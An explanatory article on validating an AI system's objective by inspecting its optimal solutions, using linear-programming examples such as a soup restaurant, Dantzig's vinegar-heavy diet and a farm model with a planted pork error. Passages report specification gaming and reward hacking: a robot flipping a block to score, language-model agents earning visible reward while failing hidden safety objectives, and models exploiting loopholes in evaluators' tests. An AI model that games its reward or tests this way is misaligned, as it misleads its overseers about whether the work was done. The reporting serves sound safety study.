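# Checking an AI system's objective by examining its optimal solutions

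## What does it mean to check an objective by looking at its optimum?

Checking an objective by its optimum means working out what a computer would do if it pursued a written goal as well as possible, then asking whether anyone wants that result. The method comes from operations research, which uses mathematical models to plan things like factory output, deliveries and staffing. Operations researchers solve a model, look at the answer, and sometimes find that the goal they wrote down was not quite the one they had in mind. AI developers face a similar problem because they train many systems to score well on a numerical goal. A system that acts on a badly written goal may do harm before anyone spots the mistake, so a check that works beforehand would be useful.

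### Objectives, constraints and corners

An optimization problem has quantities that a person is free to choose. The objective is the quantity that an optimizer must make as large or as small as possible. Constraints are conditions that a solution must meet, and a solution that meets all of them is feasible. An optimum is a feasible solution that no other feasible solution beats on the objective.

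Beck and Guttmann-Beck, in *Linear Programming Formulations*, a textbook chapter, use the example of a restaurant that makes two soups. A litre of chicken soup takes 3 kilograms of chicken and 1 of vegetables, and earns $7 after the cost of ingredients. A litre of vegetable soup takes 2 kilograms of chicken and 6 of vegetables, and earns $11. The restaurant can buy at most 12 kilograms of chicken and 12 of vegetables. With x₁ for litres of chicken soup and x₂ for litres of vegetable soup, the problem is:

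maximize 7x₁ + 11x₂

subject to 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 12 (chicken), x₁ + 6x₂ ≤ 12 (vegetables), and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

This is a linear program, meaning that the objective and the finitely many constraints are all weighted sums of the variables.

Because this problem has only two variables, we can draw it on a graph, with chicken soup on the horizontal axis and vegetable soup on the vertical axis. Each constraint is a straight line with forbidden plans on one side. The plans that satisfy every constraint form the feasible region, a four-sided shape with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1.5) and (0, 2). All the plans that earn $14 lie on one straight line across this shape, and the plans that earn more lie on parallel lines further out. As the line slides outward, the last point of the region it touches is the optimum. That point is the corner (3, 1.5), so the restaurant should make 3 litres of chicken soup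 and 1.5 litres of vegetable soup, for a profit of $37.50.

At that corner the restaurant uses up all of its chicken and vegetables, so both constraints are binding, meaning they hold with nothing to spare. In their lecture notes *Linear Programs*, Van Roy and Mason prove a similar result for any number of variables. The region becomes a many-sided solid, and if it has corners and the problem has an optimum, at least one corner is optimal. It follows that if a factory with M scarce resources has an optimal plan, it has one that makes at most M products, even if it could make thousands. Linear programs therefore tend to give lopsided answers in which most options are set to zero, so a lopsided answer alone does not show that the objective is wrong.

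### Rewards, proxies and an upside-down block

In reinforcement learning, developers train an agent, a program that takes actions, by scoring its steps with a reward function. Training pushes the agent to collect as much reward as it can. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a task to its end. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also includes the rewards and writes a trajectory as (s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, …), where s is the state the agent is in, a is the action it takes and r is the reward it receives.

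*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the agent's goal as finding a policy that earns the most total reward over time. The policy is like the restaurant's production plan, and total reward is like its profit. If the designer knows exactly how the environment responds to each action, and the states and actions are few enough to list, a computer can calculate the best policy directly. In larger problems, training has to search for a good policy, and it may not find the best one.

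Designers can seldom write down everything they want, so they write a proxy, a measurable stand-in. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a robot whose job is to move a mug. The designer wants the mug in the right place reasonably soon, with the mug and everything around it unbroken. But the designer might write a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalizes it for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place. An objective is misspecified when it differs from what the designer wants, as this formula easily could.

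Not every numerical difference matters, though. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts a reward as misspecified when it ranks outcomes differently from the true objective. Suppose the restaurant's accountant enters every profit at twice its real value. The model then reports $75 instead of $37.50, but the ranking of plans and the recommended soups stay the same. The survey also defines a "proxy gap", the true score minus the written score. The doubled profits would look badly wrong by that measure even though the recommendation is unchanged, so the ranking seems the better guide to what an optimizer will do.

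When the ranking does go wrong, the usual result is reward hacking, where the agent scores well on the written reward without doing what its designers wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. Stacking the blocks would have earned this reward, but this is fairly hard. The agent instead turned the red block upside down, which put its bottom face on top.

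Krakovna and colleagues blame the reward, not the learning algorithm, which worked correctly. They note that a fuller reward would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. It is easy to miss one of these conditions. In hindsight, anyone who had asked for the easiest way to raise the bottom of a block might have thought of flipping it, but it is much less clear whether people think of such things beforehand.

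Newer systems still have this problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading language models, without training on the task, systematically earned high visible reward while doing worse on hidden safety objectives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that models have become better at finding loopholes in evaluators' tests.

### Two meanings of "degenerate"

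Krakovna and colleagues warn that an overly broad specification may be easier to satisfy with a "degenerate solution", and Wang and colleagues write of "degenerate shortcuts". Both use "degenerate" loosely, as AI researchers generally do. A degenerate optimum in this sense satisfies the written objective but seems absurd or trivial to the people who wrote it.

The soup problem can easily produce an absurd optimum. Suppose the owner, worried about bills, changes the objective to "spend as little as possible on ingredients" and leaves the constraints alone. A litre of either soup costs $16 in ingredients, so the optimum is to cook nothing. That plan meets every constraint but is useless to a restaurant. A person who knows the purpose has to look at the plan, because the mathematics would be the same for an owner who wanted to close for the week, and that owner would find nothing wrong with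 the answer.

In linear programming, "degenerate" has an exact meaning unrelated to absurdity. A problem with n variables needs n independent binding constraints to fix a corner. Frankovich and Gupta (2009), in *15.093*, notes for an MIT optimization course, call such a point degenerate if more than n constraints bind there. If the restaurant has its original profits but can store only 4.5 litres of soup in total, the problem gains the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4.5. The best plan, 3 litres plus 1.5 litres, uses exactly that much, so three lines now run through a corner that two would fix. The corner is technically degenerate, but the plan is still sensible and its profit is unchanged. An absurd optimum, such as the cook-nothing plan, can also be nondegenerate, since only the two constraints that forbid negative quantities bind at (0, 0).

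Technical degeneracy is mostly a nuisance for solvers. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, may take several steps at such a corner without improving the objective. Gass and Harris (2001), in *Degeneracy*, note that in rare cases it can repeat the same steps forever unless the software has a rule to prevent it. *Characterization of petroleum refinery LP results under conditions of degeneracy*, a study of refinery planning, describes degeneracy as inevitable in most large linear programs, so a solver's report that a model is degenerate is not evidence of a mistake in the objective.

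An objective can also have several optima. Beck and Guttmann-Beck change the restaurant's objective to 6x₁ + 4x₂, as if the soups earned $6 and $4 a litre. The profit line is now parallel to the chicken constraint, so it leaves the region along a whole edge, and every plan on that edge between (3, 1.5) and (4, 0) earns $24. Such ties are common in practice. *Multiple optimal solutions*, a documentation page from the solver company Gurobi, gives the example of staffing, where the cost typically depends on how many people work on a given day and not on which people.

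The vocabulary is confusing because some authors also use "degenerate" when describing ties. *Degeneracy graphs* (Gal, 2001) uses "primal degeneracy" for a corner with surplus constraints and calls a problem "dual degenerate" when it meets the condition for several optima. "Multiple optima" is the plainer name. Ties matter to anyone who inspects solutions, since a solver may well return only one of the tied optima. An owner who saw only the plan with 4 litres of chicken soup and no vegetable soup might look for a fault in the profit figures, even though a more balanced plan scores exactly as well.

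### Three questions about a goal

People often run together three separate questions about whether a system has the right goal.

One question is whether the programmers coded the model as intended. Operations researchers call checking this verification, and Gass and Harris (2001), in *Verification*, define it as checking that the software is free of errors and does what the analyst meant it to do. Suppose someone types 17 for the profit on chicken soup where the analyst wrote 7. The optimum changes to 4 litres of chicken soup and no vegetable soup, which the owner may well find odd, even though the analyst's objective was fine. The National Research Council's *Verification* (2012) also includes checking how accurately an algorithm solves the model's equations. If the search stopped well short of the optimum, people who judge the answer are not really judging the objective.

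Validation means checking whether a correctly coded model fits its purpose. Amazon's résumé-screening tool, which Rudner and Toner discuss, shows how a system can fail validation without having a bug. The tool learned to give high ratings to applicants who resembled people the company had already hired, as a stand-in for finding strong applicants. This led it to mark down résumés that contained phrases like "women's chess club captain". The engineers noticed the problem after several months.

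*Validation* (Gass and Harris, 2001) distinguishes predictive validity from face validity. Predictive validity is how well a model forecasts events that its builders did not use in making it. To establish face validity, people examine the model's assumptions and data, and experts who know the real situation review its results. Predictive validity is of little use for checking an objective. A cook can test whether 12 kilograms of chicken makes 4 litres of soup, but no measurement will settle whether the restaurant should maximize this week's profit. To judge that, somebody has to look at what the objective recommends and say whether it is what they want.

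A trained agent may not pursue the objective that its developers gave it, even if they wrote the reward well, because it can learn a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in new situations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this goal misgeneralization and separates it from cases in which the specification itself is flawed. Studying the reward alone would not reveal what the agent had learned.

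Checking an objective by its optimum is a form of validation. Rudner and Toner recommend something close to it, telling policymakers to ask what objective a system has and what perverse behaviour optimizing it could cause. They also wrote in 2021 that AI had no widely applicable procedure for ensuring that a system would behave as its designers wanted.

Operations research offers three kinds of check. Analysts can solve the model and look for absurdities in the most extreme parts of the answer, as George Dantzig, a founder of linear programming, did with the diets a model produced for him. They can vary the doubtful inputs and see how much the answer changes, which is called sensitivity analysis. Or they can ask the people who would have to live with the optimal plan whether they would accept it.

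## Why do optimal solutions expose mistakes in an objective?

Mistakes in an objective are more likely to show in its optimal solution than in an ordinary one. Suppose an objective scores production plans by profit, and the profit figure for one product is too high. A plan picked at random would usually contain only some of that product, so the error would do little damage. But an optimizer picks the plan with the highest score, and the error raises the scores of plans that contain a lot of that product.

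### One wrong price can take over a plan

Suppose the soup restaurant considers a third soup, which takes 2 kilograms of chicken and 2 of vegetables per litre. Four litres of this mixed soup use 8 kilograms of each ingredient, the same as 2 litres of chicken soup and 1 litre of vegetable soup, which together earn $25. The mixed soup is therefore worth making only if it earns more than $6.25 a litre. If it really earns $6, the best plan is still 3 litres of chicken soup and 1.5 litres of vegetable soup, which earns $37.50.

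Now suppose someone enters the mixed soup's profit as $6.50 per litre, which is 50 cents too high. Each swap towards mixed soup then seems to increase profit, and the gain per litre never shrinks, so swapping continues until no other soup is left. The new optimum is 6 litres of mixed soup and nothing else. The calculated profit is $39, but the restaurant earns $36.

Swaps like these also explain why an optimal plan never needs more products than there are scarce resources. *Solutions of Linear Programs*, a set of lecture notes, proves this by showing that a plan with more products than that always allows a swap among them that leaves the use of every resource unchanged. When the plan is optimal, the swap cannot raise profit in either direction, so profit stays the same. The planner can then keep swapping until one product reaches zero, and repeat this until the plan has no more products than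 scarce resources. With few constraints and many possible products, the few products in the plan tend to take large shares, including any that are there by mistake.

Agricultural economists have often run into this problem. Howitt (1991), in *Positive Mathematical Programming*, gives the example of a region where farmers grow 3 acres of wheat and 2 of oats. Wheat earns more per acre on average, and land is the only scarce resource, so a linear program plants all 5 acres with wheat. Howitt attributes this to the model treating every acre of wheat as equally profitable, when costs rise or yields fall as wheat spreads onto worse land. That mistake would be hard to spot in a list of average profits, but anyone who has been to the region would notice that the solution has no oats.

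### The best-looking option is usually overrated

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that figures can be overstated without typing errors or bad models, even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. In its simplest example, three projects are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each with a standard error (the typical size of a miss) of 1 and chooses the project with the highest estimate. That estimate is 0.85 on average, so the analyst should expect the chosen project to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

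The overestimate grows with the number of options. With 10 equally good options, the best-looking one appears about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is, and with 100 options, about 2.5. Any single estimate has only about a 2% chance of being too high by 2 standard deviations or more, but among 100 independent estimates there is about a 90% chance that at least one is, and the analyst picks the highest. These figures don't carry over directly to a linear program, where thousands of plans share the same few profit figures and so share their errors.

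The curse is weaker when some options really are better than others. In *Correction to*, which fixes a mistake in their original simulation, Smith and Winkler (2007) look at three options whose true values are one standard error apart. The expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 reported in the original paper, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. When the values are three standard errors apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time.

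An option's score can be inflated even when choosing that option does no harm. When all three projects are worth zero, the analyst loses nothing by choosing any of them, and the only sign of error is a forecast that turns out too high. A surprisingly good score is thus a reason to check the inputs, even if the plan looks fine. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what the analyst would have expected beforehand. This works if the analyst knows roughly how large the errors are, but people who have overlooked a flaw in their objective don't know that.

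### Portfolios that maximize errors

Investment managers have argued for decades about how errors affect optimal solutions, because the inputs to their optimizers are mostly guesses. The standard method, mean-variance optimization, divides money among securities by trading off expected return against the variance of returns. Michaud (1989) argued in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* that the method's major problem is that it tends to maximize the effects of errors in its inputs. Without constraints, it can do worse than splitting the money equally.

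Broadie, in *Computing Efficient Frontiers using Estimated Parameters*, shows why optimal solutions expose mistakes in an objective, using an example of two securities that each truly return 1% a month. An investor estimates the returns at 1.4% and 0.4%. If the investor splits the money equally, the errors mostly cancel, and the estimated return of 0.9% is only 0.1 percentage points off. If the investor maximizes estimated return, all the money goes into the first security, and the estimate is 0.4 percentage points too high.

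Broadie also simulated 24 months of returns for five securities whose true averages were known. The third security averaged 4.2% a month in the simulated sample, but its true average was 1.4%. The portfolio with the highest estimated return consisted entirely of that security, even though another had a true average of 2.2%. For an investor who balanced return against risk, the estimated return exceeded the actual return by 4.7 percentage points a year when there were 5 securities to choose from and by 10.6 points when there were 40. These last two figures assume four years of data and some way to halve the errors in the estimated averages.

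The portfolio with the highest expected return is a corner solution that puts everything into one security, so nothing offsets the error in that security's estimated return. The portfolio with the lowest variance usually holds many securities, and Broadie found that investors could estimate it more accurately. But Zhao, Chakrabarti and Muthuraman argue that even small unbiased errors can make minimum-variance portfolios perform badly, because optimization amplifies the errors.

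*Error Maximization*, a chapter in a guide for practitioners, argues that critics overstate the harm this does. If several assets have similar returns and risks, a small error can greatly change the recommended weights, but the resulting portfolio will perform much like the correct one. In 2006, the investment researcher Mark Kritzman argued against Michaud using a portfolio of eight countries' stock markets with nearly identical estimated returns.

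In *Comment on*, a reply to Kritzman, Michaud (2019) reran the eight-country example with simulated data. Judged by the original inputs, at the middle of three risk-aversion settings, the portfolio optimized on those inputs scored 3.3, an equal split scored 3.0, and portfolios optimized on simulated samples averaged 1.3. In Kritzman's other example, with four very different assets, optimization did about as well as an equal split. Michaud is not neutral, since he runs an investment firm and offers a rival method as a remedy, but his eight-country result seems hard to reconcile with the view that errors among similar assets do little harm.

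Both sides agree that small input errors can change the recommended plan a lot, which is the more important point for checking an objective. Reviewers look at the plan, so they have a good chance of noticing such a change. They may also notice changes that cost very little. For example, the all-mixed-soup menu looks nothing like the correct one but earns only $1.50 less.

### When the objective leaves something out

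In these examples the objective contains a wrong number. A more worrying mistake for AI is to leave out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case and proves conditions under which it leads to disaster.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" describes the state of the world by L attributes, all of which a person values. The person's utility U is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s are possible, and C also rises with every attribute, so the attributes compete for shared resources. Each attribute k has a lowest possible value, b_k. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and rises with each of those J. The robot then changes the world step by step, moving only through possible states, and eventually raises the proxy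 as high as the constraint allows.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100. The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because the other two are harder to measure.

Suppose the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero. If the system starts with revenue and engagement at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, utility is 18. The system could first move to 5 on all four attributes, where utility reaches its maximum of 20. But the proxy can still rise, and it is highest when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start. Anyone who sees all four numbers can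 tell that the designer forgot diversity and well-being, because both are zero, but the mistake is hidden from someone who sees only that revenue and engagement have more than doubled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens in general. If the robot's changes settle down to a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. That would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final. Much the same reasoning applies to the soups, where anything that doesn't contribute enough to the objective drops to zero.

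A low value is not always a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. The main theorem gives a condition for the harm to have no limit. For every utility level u, the possible states with utility at least u must form a compact set, which here means one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. This condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and any level u, however low, optimizing the proxy eventually drives utility down to u or below, as long as a missing attribute can fall far enough.

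The proof that the condition makes proxies dangerous has four steps:

1. Pick any utility level u and consider all possible states that are at least that good. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score in the set.
2. From that state, lower a missing attribute and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. This is possible if the missing attribute's minimum is low enough, and it gives a higher proxy score than any state in the set has.
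3. Any possible state with such a high proxy score must therefore lie outside the set, so its utility is below u.
4. The robot keeps pushing the proxy towards its maximum, so it eventually reaches states like that.

Conversely, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the set is not compact for some u, there are a proxy and a path along which the proxy rises as far as possible while utility keeps returning to at least u.

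Diminishing returns are a natural way to meet the condition. As an attribute grows, each further unit of resources spent on it adds less utility, and eventually almost none. Without diminishing returns, the danger can disappear. For example, suppose utility is the sum of two attributes, and the only constraint is that this sum cannot exceed 10. Moving resources from one attribute to the other then leaves utility unchanged, so a proxy that counts only one of them does no harm.

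Other changes to the assumptions also help. If the robot must leave every missing attribute unchanged, a suitable proxy matches utility on every state the robot can reach, so every gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. This is hard in practice, because the designer would need to protect attributes that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can update the proxy as the world changes, but that alone is not enough. In the worst case, the robot could sacrifice a huge amount of a missing attribute for a tiny gain, and the safest choice would be to switch it off at once.

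Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that some improvement is guaranteed if the robot never wastes resources in this way and makes only small changes between updates. The person should include in the proxy the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources, and change the list as those yields change. Regularly updating the proxy while protecting the attributes missing from it leads to the best possible state, given further assumptions about the shapes of U and C.

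The theorem concerns a robot that acts on the world, but a designer can do the same calculation on paper first and check what happens to the attributes the proxy omits. This works only if the designer's model of the world includes those attributes. If the designer had left well-being out of the model as well as the proxy, the solved plan would not show what happens to well-being.

### Mistakes that a plausible optimum can hide

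Optimal solutions make overstated values much easier to notice than understated ones. Suppose the mixed soup really earns $10 a litre and someone enters $6. The optimum is the familiar 3 litres of chicken soup and 1.5 of vegetable soup, which looks sensible. The restaurant earns $37.50 when it could earn $60, but the mistake is hard to see from the plan because products the optimizer rejects don't appear in it.

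Some mistakes change the optimum too little for anyone to notice. If the restaurant overstates the profit on chicken soup by 50 cents, the best plan stays the same and only the reported profit changes. A single mistake like this is harmless, though it may matter if prices or supplies change.

Other mistakes matter only in situations that the model leaves out. An objective with no penalty for wasted food works well in a model where every litre sells, but badly in a week when customers stay away. Rewards learned from human preferences can have the same weakness. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) considers a learned reward that mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature, and derives how training on it shifts a language model's outputs. The reward can look accurate on the training data because the feature happens to correlate with quality there.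 If that correlation no longer holds once people use the language model, the same training can lower the share of acceptable answers. Someone who examined the highest-scoring answers from the training data could easily approve of them.

A reviewer can also share the author's mistake. Amazon's résumé-screening tool favoured people who resembled past hires, and a manager who saw past hires as the model of a good candidate might have found its recommendations reasonable. Adding reviewers helps only if at least one of them doesn't share the mistake.

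A plausible optimum is thus much weaker evidence than an absurd one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half of all objectives contain a serious mistake, and that reviewers call the optimum absurd for 60% of the mistaken objectives but only 5% of the sound ones. An absurd optimum then raises the chance that the objective is mistaken from 50% to about 92%, while a plausible one lowers it only to about 30%.

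An absurd verdict is strong evidence of a mistake in the objective only if reviewers rarely reject good plans. If they called 30% of sound optima absurd, an absurd verdict would raise the chance of a mistake to only about 67%. Reviewers could easily make this error with linear programs, whose corner solutions can look strange even when the objective is right. They need to distinguish bad plans from merely unfamiliar ones.

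A plausible result can also be weak evidence that the objective is right, because the modeller may have constrained the model to produce it. McCarl and Spreen (1997), in *Validation of Programming Models*, say that modellers frequently validate such models only superficially. Howitt describes modellers who add constraints until the optimum resembles what farmers already do. The optimum then looks reasonable because the constraints rule out most alternatives, including absurd ones that a mistaken objective might favour. In the wheat example, limits of 3 acres of wheat and 2 of oats would reproduce the farmers' choice, but the objective would still be wrong about wheat's profitability when someone used the model to predict the effect of a new subsidy.

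Even when an optimal solution really is absurd, it may not show which part of the model is wrong. Investors usually blame extreme portfolios on errors in estimated returns, but *Extreme mean-variance solutions* (2009) argues that they result more from models whose only realistic constraint is a budget limit. An investor who adjusted the return estimates until the portfolio looked normal would be correcting the wrong part of the model.

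## How do operations researchers read an extreme solution?

When an optimal plan contains a strange number, operations researchers ask why that number scored so well. They look for a wrong figure in the data, a constraint that nobody wrote down, or an objective that rewards the wrong thing. George Dantzig ran into all three problems in the early 1950s, when he used a computer to plan his meals.

### Dantzig's diet

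In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) describes testing the simplex method, which he invented, on the problem of choosing a diet. In 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days finding the cheapest adequate diet, which cost $39.69 a year. A few years later, after he had moved to the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California, his doctor told him to lose weight. Diets left him hungry, so this time he decided to maximize the feeling of being full instead of minimizing cost.

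He measured fullness by a food's weight minus the weight of its water. He limited himself to under 1,500 calories a day and fed data on more than 500 foods into RAND's IBM 701 computer. He planned to eat whatever the computer recommended, although his colleague Ray Fulkerson objected that they solved models for other people to follow.

Dantzig's wife, Anne, thought the first menu was a bit weird but conceivable, until he added that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source described vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so all of its weight counted as filling. Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food and removed it. The 1,500-calorie limit should also have ruled out this menu. For 500 gallons to fit, the data must have given vinegar at most 3 calories a gallon, when it has hundreds. There was probably a second error in the data, which Dantzig didn't have to find once he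 had removed vinegar.

The next menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig tried dissolving four in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out. Bouillon cubes contain a lot of salt, which has weight but no water or calories, so they scored well on his objective. He asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, and the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig limited himself to three cubes a day. He says this was how upper bounds on variables in linear programming began.

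The third menu included two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted that Dantzig would even make it to the hospital if he ate that much, and offered him a couple of cupfuls at most. He put an upper bound on bran and solved the model again. The new menu was almost the same, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead of the bran.

The vinegar came from bad data. The bouillon cubes and the bran came from missing limits that any human eater would have taken for granted. The molasses came from Dantzig's previous fix. He had limited the bran without changing the reasons it scored well, so the next best solution was molasses, which he says had quite similar nutritional contents. He could have kept banning foods this way for a long time and still gotten bad menus.

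Dantzig never changed the objective, though choosing it was arguably the biggest mistake. Dry weight is a doubtful measure of fullness, since it counts salt in full but leaves out the water in soup or an apple. The missing limits allowed the absurd quantities, which were optimal because they scored so well on this measure.

In the end, Anne got tired of the game. She told Dantzig that the computer's menus contained some good ideas she could use, and put him on her own diet. He lost 22 pounds. The menus were useful to someone who could pick out the sensible parts, but his weight loss doesn't show that the computed diet worked, because he never followed it. Dantzig was writing about forty years later, so the quantities may not be exact.

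### A plan with no rural parcels

A zero can be as revealing as 500 gallons. Suppose a delivery firm has 100 driver-hours a day. A parcel for an address in town takes 1 hour to deliver and a rural parcel takes 4. The firm wants to deliver as many parcels as possible. With t for town parcels and r for rural ones, the problem is:

maximize t + r

subject to t + 4r ≤ 100, and t, r ≥ 0.

The optimum is 100 town parcels and 0 rural ones. Each rural parcel would use up the time for four town parcels, so adding one would lower the total by three.

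The analyst has to ask whether the firm would accept this plan. A courier that competes for business in town might accept it. A postal service that has promised to serve everyone would not, and for that firm the zero reveals a gap in the objective, which counts parcels regardless of who receives them.

Suppose the manager responds by requiring at least 10 rural parcels. These take 40 hours, which leaves 60 hours for the town, so the new optimum is 60 town parcels and 10 rural ones. The total falls from 100 to 70. The manager now knows that the requirement means 30 fewer deliveries, and may want to raise or lower it.

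The new plan delivers only the 10 rural parcels required, which shows that the objective still favours the town. If some rural addresses were 3 hours away and others 6, the optimum would serve the nearest ones and might never reach the rest. The plan would still meet the requirement, much as Dantzig's diet met its limit on bran by switching to molasses.

Suppose the manager drops the requirement and instead changes the objective to count each rural parcel as w parcels. The optimum is still 100 town parcels if w is below 4, and it becomes 25 rural parcels and no town parcels if w is above 4. If w is exactly 4, every plan that uses all the hours is optimal. No weight makes a mixed plan the only optimum, so a manager who wants a mix needs a constraint, or an objective in which each extra delivery to the same area counts for less.

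The zero could have had other causes. If a rural delivery really took 0.4 hours and someone left out the decimal point, the correct plan would be 250 rural parcels and none for the town. The model might also lack a limit on demand. If only 80 town parcels were waiting, the firm would have 20 hours left over and would deliver 5 rural parcels without being required to.

### When a model has no optimum

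Some faulty models never produce a plan to inspect. A model is unbounded if its objective can improve without limit, and infeasible if no plan meets all of its constraints. *Locating Minimal Infeasible Constraint Sets in Linear Programs* argues that now that computers and software have improved, the hard part of linear programming is formulating large models correctly rather than solving them.

*Fixing Improperly Working Models* (McCarl and Spreen, 1997) gives an example of an unbounded model in which a firm buys an input for $1 and makes it into a product that sells for $3. Nothing limits how much the firm can buy or sell, so its profit can grow without end. Solvers usually stop when they detect this and give the analyst little information about the cause. GAMS, which makes modelling software, notes in *Dealing with Models that are Unbounded* (2020) that a solver typically reports only one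 unbounded variable, if any.

The usual remedy is to add limits far above any realistic quantity and solve the model again. When McCarl and Spreen cap sales at 100,000 units, the solution is to buy 100,000 units of the input and sell 100,000 units of the product, so an analyst knows to check how the model handles those purchases and sales.

The variable that hits the cap is not always the faulty one. In *A Note on Fixing Misbehaving Mathematical Programs*, McCarl (1998) takes a model of two farms, enters one farm's cattle price in cents instead of dollars, and removes the limits on rented land. With caps of a million, the solution has that farm fattening a million cattle and renting a huge amount of land to feed them. An analyst might reasonably notice the missing land limits first and restore them, which would give the model an optimum but leave each animal on that farm bringing in $76,415.

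An infeasible model has the opposite problem, because its constraints are too restrictive for any plan to satisfy them all. Chinneck's *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization* (2007) defines an irreducible infeasible subset as a set of constraints that no plan can satisfy together, but that becomes satisfiable if the analyst removes any one of them. Finding such a set narrows the search, since only a few of a large model's thousands of constraints may conflict.

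Chinneck's simplest method, the deletion filter, removes each constraint in turn and checks whether the rest are still infeasible. If they are, the constraint stays out for good. If they become feasible, it goes back in. Suppose the delivery firm's model has four constraints:

- A: drivers work at most 100 hours
- B: the firm delivers at least 70 town parcels
- C: the firm delivers at least 10 rural parcels
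- D: the firm delivers at most 90 town parcels

The promised deliveries take 110 hours, so no plan works. Removing A makes the problem feasible, so the filter puts A back, and the same happens with B and C. Removing D leaves the problem infeasible, so D stays out. This leaves A, B and C as the conflicting set. The filter finds only one conflicting set at a time, so the analyst has to repair the conflict and check the model again.

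The filter doesn't tell the firm whether to hire more drivers or break a promise. *Finding a Useful Subset of Constraints for Analysis in an Infeasible Linear Program* likewise uses algorithms to isolate the conflict and leaves people or AI assistants to explain the error. Ordinary software can now isolate the conflict. For example, MathWorks' *Investigate Linear Infeasibilities* documents a function that finds subsets of conflicting constraints.

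Other methods allow a plan to violate constraints and identify which ones it violates. Chinneck describes an "elastic" version of a model in which a plan may violate any constraint, and the solver minimizes the total violation. In the parcel model, the smallest total comes from delivering 2.5 too few rural parcels, because this saves the same 10 hours as dropping 10 town parcels. The firm should be careful about taking this as advice, because total violation is just a new objective that also puts rural customers last.

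Irreducible subsets can also explain why a solution contains zeros. Chinneck describes a network whose structure forces every flow to be zero. The analyst adds a requirement that some flow be positive, which makes the model infeasible, and then looks for the conflicting constraints. McCarl credits Greenberg, who developed a computer system for analysing such models, with the related idea of a "forcing substructure", a group of constraints that leaves certain variables only one possible value.

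The analyst can quickly test the parcel plan this way by requiring at least one rural parcel. The model is still feasible, with 96 town parcels and 1 rural one, so the constraints allowed rural deliveries. The original plan had no rural parcels because of the objective or the numbers in the model. If the model had included the fact that none of the firm's vans could use rural roads, the requirement would have made it infeasible.

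### Tracing an absurd number to its source

McCarl calls unbounded and infeasible models the easy cases because the solver reports the problem. It gives no warning when it returns an optimum for a flawed model, so someone has to know roughly what the answer should look like to notice the error.

McCarl and Spreen plant an error in a model of a farm to show how to trace a bad answer. Corn sells for $2.50 a bushel, soybeans for $6 a bushel and pork for 50 cents a pound. An acre yields 120 bushels of corn at a cost of $200, or 50 bushels of soybeans at a cost of $100. A hog eats 20 bushels of corn and needs $20 of other inputs. The error is that each hog yields 1,000 pounds of pork, when about 150 would be reasonable.

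The optimal plan sells 3.6 million pounds of pork and grows no soybeans. McCarl and Spreen start with the soybeans, which have a reduced cost of $2,480 an acre, meaning that profit would fall by this much for each acre that the farm had to plant with them. They then work backwards, using a method they call budgeting:

1. An acre of soybeans earns only $200, while the model values an acre of land at $2,680. This value is the land's shadow price, the extra profit from having one more acre.
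2. Land is worth so much because an acre of corn produces 120 bushels, which the model values at $24 each. That comes to $2,880, or $2,680 after costs.
3. Corn is worth $24 a bushel because a hog turns 20 bushels into $500 of pork. After the other inputs, $480 remains, which is $24 for each bushel.
4. The $500 comes from 1,000 pounds of pork per hog, which anyone who knows hogs will recognize as a mistake.

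With the corrected figure of 150 pounds of pork per hog, corn is worth $2.75 a bushel as feed, so an acre of corn earns $130. An acre of soybeans still earns $200, so the farm should grow only soybeans, which the faulty plan left out.

McCarl and Spreen then correct the hog error and introduce a different one, a corn yield of 1,200 bushels an acre instead of 120. The new plan sells 5.4 million pounds of pork. This time they use row summing, which lists how much each activity adds to or uses from a constraint. The pork constraint shows that each hog yields a sensible 150 pounds, but that there are 36,001 hogs. The corn constraint shows that these hogs eat 720,020 bushels, nearly all of it grown at the impossible yield.

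Both errors lead to solutions with far too much pork, so an analyst who guessed the cause from the excess pork could easily correct the wrong number. The objective, profit, was fine in both cases.

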